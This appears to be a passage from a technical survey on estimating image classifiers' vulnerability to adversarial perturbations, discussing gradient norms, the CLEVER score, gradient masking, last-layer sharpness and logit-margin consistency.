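The same theory predicts that larger images make networks more vulnerable. At standard initialisation, a unit with $d$ inputs has weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which keeps its output at about the same size for any $d$. But an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can push all $d$ inputs in the harmful direction at once, and the effects add up to $d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this growth holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. The average gradient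 norm rose linearly with $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Stronger PGD training weakened the dependence and eventually removed it, but also reduced accuracy.

Gradient norms were also much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap widened during training. Anyone using the norm as a score therefore has to calibrate it on images the network hasn't trained on.

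These results are averages over many images, so they don't show that the norm correctly ranks individual images by their vulnerability within one network. The relation between averages can also fail to hold when something other than the training method changes. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the local slope of ResNet-18 on three datasets. The slope was steepest on medical images (0.57), followed by CIFAR-100 (0.29) and ImageNet (0.17). But the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, succeeded least often on medical images (37%), more often on CIFAR-100 (62%) and most often on ImageNet (95%).

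### Gradient norm and confidence on single inputs

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss splits into two factors:

$$\|\nabla_x L\| = (1 - p_y)\,\|\nabla_x g\|$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, and $g$ is that class's logit minus the other class's logit, or minus a weighted average of the other logits when there are more than two classes.

Two inputs can have the same gradient norm even though one is much easier to flip. An input with $p_y = 0.9$ and a slope $\|\nabla_x g\|$ of 10 has a gradient norm of 1, and so does an input with $p_y = 0.99$ and a slope of 100. Their logit gaps are 2.2 and 4.6, so if the slopes stay constant, the labels flip at distances of 0.22 and 0.046, and the second input needs a perturbation only about a fifth as large. The gradient norm doesn't reflect this difference because it is the slope multiplied by $1 - p_y$, whereas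 the estimated margin is the logit gap divided by the slope.

The norm also depends on which label goes into the loss. A confidently misclassified image has $p_y$ near zero, so its gradient may be large even if no small perturbation would change the network's wrong answer. Using the predicted class instead of the true one avoids this problem, and it also works for a deployed network, which has no true label.

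On real images the norm partly reflects confidence. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), it averaged 1.09 on training images with a correct-class probability between 0.90 and 0.95, and 0.82 on those between 0.98 and 0.99. But the factor $1 - p_y$ falls about fivefold over that range, so the logits must have changed faster with the input on the more confident images, and the norm therefore contains information that confidence doesn't.

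Confidence also captures only part of a model's vulnerability. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a change to the input can flip the label only if the logit margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the resulting shift in the logits. For a margin of 2, the logits have to move by at least 1.41. The margin therefore determines the minimum distance the logits must move, but doesn't measure how easily an attacker can move them.

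Probabilities also barely differ among the safest inputs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that softmax probabilities saturate quickly away from the decision boundary, while the size of the logits still reflects how difficult an input is. With two classes, logit margins of 20 and 40 both give a probability of exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

In an early test of confidence as a predictor, Raina and Gales (2023, *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*) measured the smallest successful FGSM perturbation for each test image on an ordinary network. They called images "attackable" if it was below 0.05 and "robust" if it was above 0.39. They scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are in the group with the share of the group that is flagged.

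| Score | Attackable, CIFAR-10 | Attackable, CIFAR-100 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Detector trained on three other networks | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Confidence was about as good as the trained detector at identifying attackable images, but on CIFAR-100 it was poor at identifying robust ones. The scores for attackable images are high partly because F1 rises with the size of the group. If 70% of images are attackable, flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.82.

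Confidence does even worse at detecting images that have already been attacked, which is a different task from predicting vulnerability. Kalita and Singh attacked images with PGD at a budget of 2/255 and used low confidence as the sign of an attack. The AUROC was 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones.

### How CLEVER estimates the margin

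*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which estimates a radius around an input within which no perturbation can change the label.

Let $c$ be the predicted class, $j$ a rival class, and $g_j$ the logit of $c$ minus the logit of $j$. The rival can't overtake until $g_j$ falls to zero. If $g_j$ can fall by at most $L_j$ per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the input by at least $g_j(x)/L_j$. Taking the smallest such distance over all rivals gives

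$$\text{input margin} \;\ge\; \min_{j \ne c}\; \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}$$

The local Lipschitz constant $L_j$ is the largest gradient norm of $g_j$ anywhere within a chosen radius $R$ of the input, so the guarantee holds only up to $R$. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), computing a local Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-complete. CLEVER estimates it from samples instead:

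1. Draw 1,024 random points within $R$ of the input and compute the gradient norm of $g_j$ at each one.
2. Keep only the largest of these norms.
3. Repeat the first two steps 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint as $L_j$.
5. Divide $g_j(x)$ by $L_j$, cap the result at $R$, and keep the smallest value over all rivals.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory. As the number of independent draws grows, the distribution of their rescaled maximum can converge to only one of three families. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family because it has an upper limit, as do the gradient norms within the ball. The fitted distribution's upper limit can exceed every gradient norm in the sample, so it serves as an estimate of steeper slopes that the sampling missed.

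As an example, suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" with a logit of 6, and gives "dog" 3 and "truck" 1.

| Rival | Logit gap | Estimated $L_j$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Truck | 5 | 25 | 0.20 |

The CLEVER score is 0.20, and the nearer class is "truck", even though "dog" has the higher logit. Multiplying all the logits by ten would also multiply the gaps and slopes by ten, so the score would not change. CLEVER therefore avoids the scaling problem that makes raw logit margins hard to compare between networks.

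Weng and colleagues compared the CLEVER score with attacks on 11 networks. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the CW attack changed the label with an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.195, and the average CLEVER score was 0.072. The score should be the lower of the two, since an attack can only overestimate the margin and CLEVER is meant to fall below it.

When the CW attack targeted the second most likely class, the CLEVER score exceeded the size of the attack's perturbation on 1% of ImageNet images for ResNet-50 and 15% for Inception-v3. In those cases, CW had found an adversarial example inside the supposedly safe radius given by the score. The experiment checked only whether scores fell below attack distances, not whether they ranked the images correctly.

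The sampling may be part of the problem. Weng and colleagues drew points uniformly from a ball of radius 5, and in 3,072 dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies next to its surface. Nearly every sample for a CIFAR-10 image was therefore about 5 away from it, whereas the CW attack flipped labels at a distance of about 0.2. The true maximum slope over the ball would still give a valid bound, but the samples provide little information about the region where the label flips.

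A model's average behaviour around an input can be a poor guide to its worst case. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and found that adversarial training generally also improved robustness to random noise, but that training against random noise didn't generally improve robustness to attacks.

### Gradient masking

A network's gradients can be small or uninformative even though a successful perturbation exists nearby. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) showed that such masking can make CLEVER overrate a network's robustness. The example adds a first step to a vulnerable network that rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 evenly spaced levels. This barely affects the predictions, because ordinary images store only 256 levels. But the rounded value is constant between levels, so the gradient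 is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients and rates the network as highly robust, although it is as easy to attack as before.

CLEVER's theory requires a Lipschitz continuous function, which a staircase isn't, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The resulting function is Lipschitz continuous, with a very large constant, but if the ramps are narrow enough, random points almost never land on them.

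Masking can also happen by accident. A sigmoid unit, whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs, can have a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. More broadly, Goodfellow objects that CLEVER gives no warning when masking happens, so a user who gets a high score can't tell a robust network from a masked one.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied with backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique that other researchers had developed for breaking masked defences. The paper kept the rounding when computing the logits but ignored it when computing the gradient, since rounding leaves an image nearly unchanged.

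They tested this on DenseNet-121 with ImageNet images. With the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 after reducing the colour values from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. Neither step raised the score, so the masking no longer made the network look more robust. They also pointed out that CLEVER avoids softmax saturation by using logits, and that it computes gradients by backpropagation, not by comparing rounded outputs.

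This reply deals with masking by a known preprocessing step that has an obvious smooth substitute. It doesn't help users find out that they need a substitute. Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER might work for someone who knew the cause of the masking and could remove it. Weng and colleagues also accepted that the score depends on backpropagation working, so their reply doesn't resolve the case of saturated units inside the network.

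Training can also produce misleading gradients, in which case there is no separate step to replace. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM examples with a perturbation budget of 8/255 had 84.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Weng and colleagues expected random sampling to escape small regions with bad gradients, but their masking experiments covered only the two preprocessing steps.

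A certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant would remove the problem, because it covers every point in the region instead of a sample. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes such bounds and compares them with PGD's success at eight radii, on one ordinarily trained network and one trained for robustness. The bounds matched the observed difference in robustness, but a comparison of two networks doesn't show how well the bounds would rank individual inputs.

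The reply also describes a version of CLEVER that includes curvature, using the largest Hessian norm estimated within the ball. This didn't consistently tighten the estimate. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, it raised the estimated radius for 82% of images when the target was the second most likely class, but for only 24% when the target was a random class.

### A single-gradient version of CLEVER

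Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, replaced the sampling with measurements at the input itself. They studied attacks that make an object detector miss a pedestrian. Their margin $g$ is the logarithm of the detector's confidence in the pedestrian minus the logarithm of the detection threshold. With slope $b$ and curvature $\kappa$ along the direction in which $g$ falls fastest, the estimated distance to a missed detection is

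$$r = \frac{2g}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa g}}$$

Without curvature this is $g/b$, the margin divided by its slope. For images with several people, they used the smallest distance.

They compared this score with the number of steps each attack needed to succeed. For PGD, the Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.975 on one dataset of street scenes and 0.922 on another. For an attack with a different objective, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701.

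These are strong results for a score that needs one gradient and one curvature calculation per person. But PGD moves in small steps of fixed size, so the number of steps it needs roughly measures distance along a path that starts in the direction the score uses. The correlation therefore shows that local slopes predict the progress of a simple attack, and is weaker evidence about the smallest perturbation that would work. Xu and colleagues didn't test $g$ alone, so it isn't clear how much the slope and curvature improve the prediction beyond the detector's confidence. The detector also had no adversarial training.

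### The cost of a score and the cost of an attack

A predictor saves time only if it takes much less computation than attacking the input directly. The last row of the table uses the budgets at which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compares AutoAttack with other attack ensembles.

| Method | Computation for one input |
|---|---|
| Confidence or logit margin | 1 forward pass |
| Input gradient norm | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
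| PGD, 20 steps with 5 restarts | about 100 gradients |
| CLEVER, original settings | 512,000 gradients per rival class |
| Strong attack ensemble | 4,000 to 12,000 queries |

CLEVER takes by far the longest to compute. On the graphics card that Weng and colleagues used in 2018, each batch of 1,024 gradients took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, so the full 500 batches would take about 42 minutes per rival class. They found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough, but even that would take at least four minutes per class. The argument for using CLEVER is that it aims to estimate the margin from below, which an attack can't do.

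Simplified versions of CLEVER are faster. Zhang, Li and colleagues timed several measures on 500 CIFAR-100 images. For ResNet-18, a version of CLEVER that approximates the Lipschitz constant by the gradient at the input took about 30% as long as 20-step PGD. Their own measure, based on how quickly the predicted probabilities change with the input, took more than three times as long as PGD.

A short attack can also rank inputs by vulnerability very well. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), PGD with 20 steps and 5 restarts ordered 500 images almost exactly as AutoAttack did (Kendall tau 0.984). Different networks largely agreed on which images were hard to defend, with an average tau of 0.82. A baseline based on how difficult the images were without any attack reached 0.79, so most of that agreement had little to do with attacks. A hidden-layer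 measure could therefore seem to predict vulnerability when it only identifies images that are hard to classify, unless the test also compares it with this baseline.

A single gradient can predict vulnerability well on ordinary networks. Raina and Gales ranked images by the smallest successful FGSM perturbation, which requires one gradient and a few forward passes at different step sizes. Their ranking had a Spearman correlation of between 0.84 and 0.95 with the ranking from PGD across three architectures and two datasets.

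Attacks that take little compute are less reliable for measuring how many inputs are safe. For one of the training methods tested in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, robust accuracy was 51.3% under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. About one in six of the images that withstood PGD was therefore vulnerable to AutoAttack.

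## Does sharpness at the last hidden layer tell which inputs are vulnerable?

Sharpness at the last hidden layer predicts vulnerability to some extent, but nearly everything it measures about an input is already in the network's output probabilities. Walter and colleagues derive a short formula for relative sharpness at this layer, which depends on the input only through those probabilities and the length of its feature vector. They also found that inputs with low sharpness tend to withstand a weak attack for longer. The network's confidence alone could produce that result, and the experiment did not compare sharpness with confidence.

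### What relative sharpness is made of

Let $h$ be the feature vector at the last hidden layer, $w_j$ the weights that turn it into the logit for class $j$, and $p_j$ the probability the network gives that class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $w_j$ is $(p_j - y_j)\,h$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again with respect to $w_j$ gives the matrix $p_j(1-p_j)\,hh^\top$. The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the diagonal entries of these matrices over all classes. Multiplying it by the squared norm of all the weights $W$ gives relative sharpness:

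$$\kappa = \|W\|^2 \;\cdot\; \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) \;\cdot\; \|h\|^2$$

The first factor is the same for every input to a given network. The second factor measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are across classes. It is 0.02 if one class has probability 0.99 and another has the remaining 0.01, 0.5 if two classes split the probability equally, and 0.9 if ten classes do. The third factor is the squared length of the features.

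The second derivative of the loss doesn't depend on the label $y_j$, so an input has the same sharpness whether the network's answer is right or wrong. Like the hidden gradient, relative sharpness omits the encoder's stretch, so it can rank inputs in the wrong order.

Measuring the loss as a function of the features, as in the hidden landscape, doesn't add any information beyond the predicted probabilities $p$ either. At this layer the gradient is $W^\top(p-y)$ and the Hessian is $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W$, so for a given network and label, both depend only on $p$.

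### The bound on the loss, and a missing term

Walter and colleagues use relative sharpness to limit how much an attack on the input can raise the loss. Their proof first turns the attack into a change of weights. An attack moves the features from $h$ to $h + \Delta A h$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection and $\Delta$ is the size of the shift relative to the length of $h$. Because the last layer is linear, changing the weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta WA$ has exactly the same effect on the logits. Expanding the loss in the weights then gives

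$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \Delta\,\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W L\| \;+\; \frac{\Delta^2}{2}\,\kappa \;+\; \text{a third-order remainder}$$

They next assume that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which they take to remove the first term. They also assume that inputs have length at most 1. As before, $\Delta$ is at most $C\epsilon/r$, where $C$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant and $r$ is a lower limit on the features' length. For $K$ classes and $m$ features the result is

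$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon^2 C^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa \;+\; \frac{\epsilon^3 C^6}{24\,r^3}\,Km$$

The second term does not shrink when the loss becomes flatter. With ten classes, 512 features, $r = 5$ and $C = 10$, the bound guarantees that the loss will rise by no more than 0.1 only within a distance of about 0.004, even for an input with zero sharpness. Walter and colleagues say they did not intend the bound to be tight in practice.

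Feature length also cancels out of the curvature term if $r$ is the length of the input's own features. Sharpness contains $\|h\|^2$ and the bound divides by it, which leaves $\|W\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$. Feature length is the only thing that relative sharpness adds to the output probabilities, and it has no effect on this part of the bound.

The assumption about the minimum is a more serious problem. Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that training minimises the average loss over a dataset. At such a minimum the gradients of the individual examples cancel, but each can still be large. With cross-entropy and finite weights, the gradient for a single example with non-zero features is never zero, because the network never gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1.

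Opazo's counterexample has two classes, a single number as its input, and three training examples, all with $x = 1$. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best the model can do is give class 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.0023, more than 200 times the 0.000011 that the bound allows.

Trained networks show the same gap. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Opazo moved the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raises the loss fastest. With a shift of 0.1% of the features' length, the missing gradient term was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. The actual rise in the loss exceeded the curvature term for every image in every network at shifts of up to 0.3%, and in 98% of cases at 1%.

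Restoring the gradient gives a bound that holds for any displacement $d$ of the features:

$$L(h+d) - L(h) \;\le\; \|d\|\,\|\nabla_h L\| \;+\; \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The corrected bound no longer contains relative sharpness, and because $D$ is the same for every input, only the hidden gradient differs between inputs. For two classes, that gradient has length $(1-p_y)D$, which again depends only on the output. Turning the result into a guarantee about the input still requires a Lipschitz constant for the encoder.

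### Flat basins that end abruptly

Even with an invalid bound, sharpness could predict vulnerability in practice. Walter and colleagues tested this on four architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the sharpness without retraining by multiplying the final layer's weights by a factor $s$ between 0.25 and 50. They then measured the loss along the path of a weak PGD attack of 25 steps, each 0.001 in $\ell_2$ distance.

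At $s = 0.5$ the loss rose steadily from the first step. At $s = 50$ it stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch a basin and the point where it ends the take-off point. Larger values of $s$ gave flatter basins, and the take-off point differed from image to image.

This shape follows from the formula for the loss. With two classes and a logit margin $m$ in favour of the correct class, the scaled loss is $\ln(1+e^{-sm})$.

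| Logit margin before scaling | Loss at $s = 1$ | Loss at $s = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.00000000001 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.97 | 25 |

When $s$ is large, the loss starts to rise steeply almost exactly where the margin reaches zero and the label flips. The basin's width is then close to the distance to the decision boundary along the attack's path, a rough measure of how vulnerable the image is.

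Walter and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, images with lower sharpness had wider basins. They measured sharpness at the clean image on the unscaled network. The correlation was strong on CIFAR-10 but weaker on CIFAR-100, and they show both results as scatter plots.

This is the most direct evidence that last-layer sharpness predicts which inputs are vulnerable. But an image with a small logit margin should both reach the boundary sooner and have high sharpness, so without a comparison against the margin, the plots can't show whether sharpness predicts anything the margin doesn't. The attack was also very weak, only lowering the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from about 93% to 90.3%, so for most images the path never reached the boundary.

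An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had basins about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's, but the trace of its Hessian was somewhat higher, about 1.0 compared with 0.6. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher trace to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence. A sharpness threshold chosen for one network may therefore not work for another.

### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number, bias included, changes no label and no input margin, but it can change relative sharpness enormously.

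The table shows two inputs to a two-class network before and after multiplying the logits by 5. The weights and features have length 1 before scaling, and a bias makes up the rest of the margin.

| Logit margin before scaling | Sharpness before | Sharpness after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 11.75 |

Sharpness fell by a factor of about 90 for the confident input and rose by a factor of more than 20 for the undecided one. Scaling raises the squared weight norm by a factor of 25, but it also makes the network more confident, which lowers the middle factor. The growth in the weights has the larger effect until the scaled margin reaches about 2.4, and beyond that the rise in confidence does. Most test images have larger margins than this, so multiplying the weights by a large $s$ makes a trained network look flatter on average.

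Scaling also makes the network look harder to attack. Walter and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 against ResNet-18 at scales from 1 to 100. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 93%, the same as on clean images, and the rise closely followed the fall in sharpness. But the adversarial examples found at $s = 1$ worked on the scaled networks every time, so the scaling had only masked the gradients.

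The attacks fail because the loss has no slope, rather than because it has no curvature, which is the explanation they give. A steep loss with no curvature is the easiest kind for PGD to climb. But when the scaled margin is 200, $1-p_y$ is about $10^{-87}$, which the computer rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein observed the same failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its input gradient was zero, and PGD accomplished little. Dividing the logits by a constant brought the gradients back and lowered the measured robustness. As a remedy, they designed a loss that rescaling cannot affect:

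$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The loss is a ratio. Its numerator is the difference between the logit of the correct class and the largest of the other logits, and its denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor therefore doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss.

Language classifiers can look robust for the same reason. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, rescaled the logits of a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its average confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.98%, and its accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 89.0%. Its accuracy under an attack that replaces words with similar ones rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Most of that gain vanished when they recalibrated the model's confidence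 before attacking it. Some forms of adversarial training had accidentally made models overconfident in the same way.

### What sharpness adds to the logit margin

Someone who only wants to rank the inputs of one network can leave its logits alone. The weight norm then doesn't matter, and for two classes the score depends only on the logit margin and the feature length. For a confident prediction, $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so

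$$\ln \kappa \approx -m + 2\ln\|h\| + \text{constant}$$

Doubling the length of the features raises the sharpness score as much as lowering the margin by 1.39. Among inputs with equally long features, sharpness and the margin give the same ranking, so they have the same AUROC. Any advantage of sharpness over the margin would have to come from counting longer features as a sign of vulnerability.

There is no general reason to expect that sign to be right. When input changes move two feature vectors by the same distance, the longer vector changes less relative to its length. Longer features would indicate vulnerability if the encoder also amplified changes to those inputs more, but the score doesn't measure that amplification.

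How much feature length affects sharpness is also arbitrary, because it depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose one input has a margin of 2 and features of length 2, and another has a margin of 1 and features of length 1. With a weight norm of 1, their sharpness values are 0.84 and 0.39, so the first looks more vulnerable. Multiplying the logits by 5 doesn't change either input's vulnerability, but it changes the values to 0.009 and 0.33, so the second now looks more vulnerable.

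With more than two classes, sharpness can also disagree with the margin because it uses all the probabilities. The middle factor is 0.56 for an input whose three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but only 0.50 for an input with two classes tied at 0.5. This order is wrong, because the second input is on the decision boundary and the first has a clear favourite. The information about the other classes might still help in some cases.

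Opazo found a further ambiguity in comparing relative sharpness between networks. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but it changes the weight norm. Setting a reference class's weights to zero, which is one standard convention, doubles relative sharpness on average compared with centring the weights around their mean. Every input's score changes by the same factor, so their order is unaffected.

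Walter and colleagues similarly conclude that such measures cannot distinguish real geometric robustness from confident predictions, and they call for new measures that treat the encoder and the classifier separately.

### Flat regions around confident errors

The closed form also explains why sharpness peaks at the decision boundary during a PGD attack and then falls almost to zero. As the attack moves probability from the correct class to a wrong one, the middle factor rises to about 0.5 where the two classes tie, then drops to 0.002 when the wrong class reaches a probability of 0.999. Walter and colleagues call the flat region beyond the boundary the "uncanny valley".

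*The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) first reported the pattern. On CIFAR-10, average sharpness in all four architectures began to fall around the third of ten attack steps, while the loss kept growing. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already had fairly high sharpness, but the attacks still ended in flat regions.

Adversarial training moves these regions further from the clean image. Walter and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 12/255. In networks trained with small budgets, sharpness still peaked and then fell, but later in the attack. Networks trained with budgets above 5/255 stayed sharp throughout. A longer attack with a budget of 24/255 brought these networks' adversarial examples into flat regions too.

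A finished adversarial example can therefore be flatter than a typical clean image, so low sharpness may be a sign of an attack. In a preliminary test on one CIFAR-10 network, Walter and colleagues used a single sharpness threshold to separate clean from attacked images with 92% accuracy. Flagging images with low sharpness is the reverse of the rule for predicting vulnerability, and it can miss attacks that stop just after the label flips.

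On 500 images, an approximate version of the measure rose and fell in the same way in the four preceding layers of a WideResNet, though its values there were much larger. Walter and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to the way ReLU networks pass curvature from the output to earlier layers. They note that this argument fails for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because attention can add curvature. In a transformer, a flat loss at the last layer therefore doesn't imply a flat loss at earlier layers, even at a single point.

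### Two kinds of adversarial example

The sharpness measure discussed so far depends mostly on confidence. Flatness in the weights of the whole network could still matter by removing some of the weaknesses that attacks exploit. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, but only for one kind of adversarial example.

Some adversarial examples change non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can alter. A network retrained from a different random start tends to learn the same patterns, so these examples often fool it too. Other adversarial examples exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs.

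To separate the two, they trained four more copies of each network from different random seeds. They then measured how much the copies' average output changed between the clean image and the adversarial one, as a fraction of the usual difference between clean images of those two classes. A fraction near 0 indicates a bug, and a fraction near 1 means the copies also assign the image to a different class. They treat the fraction as a continuous scale.

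Bugs are fragile under the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. When Crawford and colleagues applied these changes to adversarial examples they had deliberately made not to transfer to the copies, about 86% were classified correctly again, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

They also plotted the loss around some adversarial examples as the input moved in random directions. The bugs lay in much sharper minima than the other examples, which suggested that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) might help. SAM trains a network to keep its loss low even after the worst small change to its weights, which favours flat regions of the weight landscape. The table compares ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM, and counts successful attacks with a fraction below 0.10 as bugs.

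| Attack budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Bugs among successes, ordinary | Bugs among successes, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

SAM helped against the smallest perturbations and made bugs much rarer, but it did not make the non-robust features harder to change. The average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation needed to change them was 0.013, or about 3/255, both with and without SAM, compared with 0.051, or about 13/255, for an adversarially trained network.

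The link to weight-space sharpness is indirect. The plots show how the loss changes with the input, and the only evidence about the weights is the effect of SAM, which could have changed the networks in other ways too. Crawford and colleagues also did not test whether sharpness at a clean image predicts whether an attack can change its predicted class. Even if sharp weights do cause bugs, measuring that sharpness would be most useful at budgets around 1/255, because at the usual 8/255 almost none of the successful attacks on these networks were bugs.

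## Do hidden features identify vulnerable inputs better than the output does?

On most adversarially trained image classifiers, the logit margin already ranks inputs well by vulnerability, and it needs only one forward pass. A score learned from the features at the last hidden layer did much better on two networks where the logit margin failed. But that score was trained on attack results, which the logit margin doesn't use, so the comparison doesn't show that the features contain anything useful that the logits lack.

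### The distance to a boundary in feature space

Because the last layer is linear, the boundary between any two classes is flat in the space of features, and the distance to it has an exact formula. Let $i$ be the predicted class, $j$ a rival class, $f_i$ and $f_j$ their logits, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ the weight vectors that produce those logits. The Euclidean distance from the feature vector to the boundary between the two classes is

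$$d_j = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

The feature margin is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that if every pair of weight vectors is the same distance $C$ apart, the feature margin equals the logit margin divided by $C$, so the two margins rank inputs identically.

The two rankings can differ if the weight vectors are unevenly spaced. Suppose one input has a logit gap of 3 and a weight distance of 1.5 to its closest rival class, and another has a gap of 4 and a distance of 4. The second input has the larger logit margin but the smaller feature margin, 1 compared with 2 for the first.

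On real networks the difference is small. Ngnawé and colleagues computed the margin at the hidden features and at the output for 26 networks. On 24 of them, the choice of margin changed the AUROC for predicting vulnerable inputs by less than one percentage point.

The feature margin contains no information about an input that isn't already in its logits. The output layer's weights are the same for every input, so two inputs with the same logits have the same feature margin, however different their features are. The gradient and curvature of the loss at the last hidden layer have the same limitation. To test whether the features add information, researchers have to use them in a way that doesn't depend only on the logits.

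### When the logit margin gives the right order

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins and input margins rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget $\epsilon$, some threshold on the logit margin separates all the vulnerable inputs from all the robust ones.

The first half of the proof constructs the threshold, which is the logit margin of the vulnerable input with the largest input margin. The other vulnerable inputs have input margins no larger than that input's, so their logit margins are no larger either. The robust inputs have larger input margins, and therefore larger logit margins.

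If even one pair of inputs has logit margins in the opposite order from their input margins, then at some budget no logit-margin threshold can separate the vulnerable inputs from the robust ones. Suppose input A has an input margin of 5/255 and a logit margin of 2, while input B has an input margin of 10/255 and a logit margin of 1. At a budget of 8/255, A is vulnerable and B is robust, but any threshold high enough to flag A also flags B.

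The theorem nearly restates the definition, and it doesn't establish which networks have the property. It also requires more than a detector needs in practice, because at one fixed budget the order of inputs within the vulnerable group or within the robust group doesn't matter.

It might seem that an encoder with a small Lipschitz constant would be margin-consistent, because its features can't move far when the input moves a little. But a Lipschitz constant only limits the logit margin from above. Rearranging CLEVER's bound, with $L$ as the most that the gap between the top two logits can change per unit of input distance, gives

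$$\text{logit margin} \;\le\; L \times \text{input margin}$$

With $L = 100$, an input with an input margin of 0.02 can have a logit margin of up to 2, and one with an input margin of 0.05 can have a logit margin of up to 5. The first input could therefore have a logit margin of 1.8 and the second only 0.5. Ranking them by logit margin would then make the second input look more vulnerable, although the first has the smaller input margin.

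Ranking inputs correctly also requires a lower limit on the ratio of logit margin to input margin, so that inputs far from the boundary can't have small logit margins. If the ratio is always between 50 and 75, the logit margin correctly orders any two inputs whose input margins differ by more than a factor of 1.5. The closer the ratio is to constant, the fewer ranking mistakes are possible.

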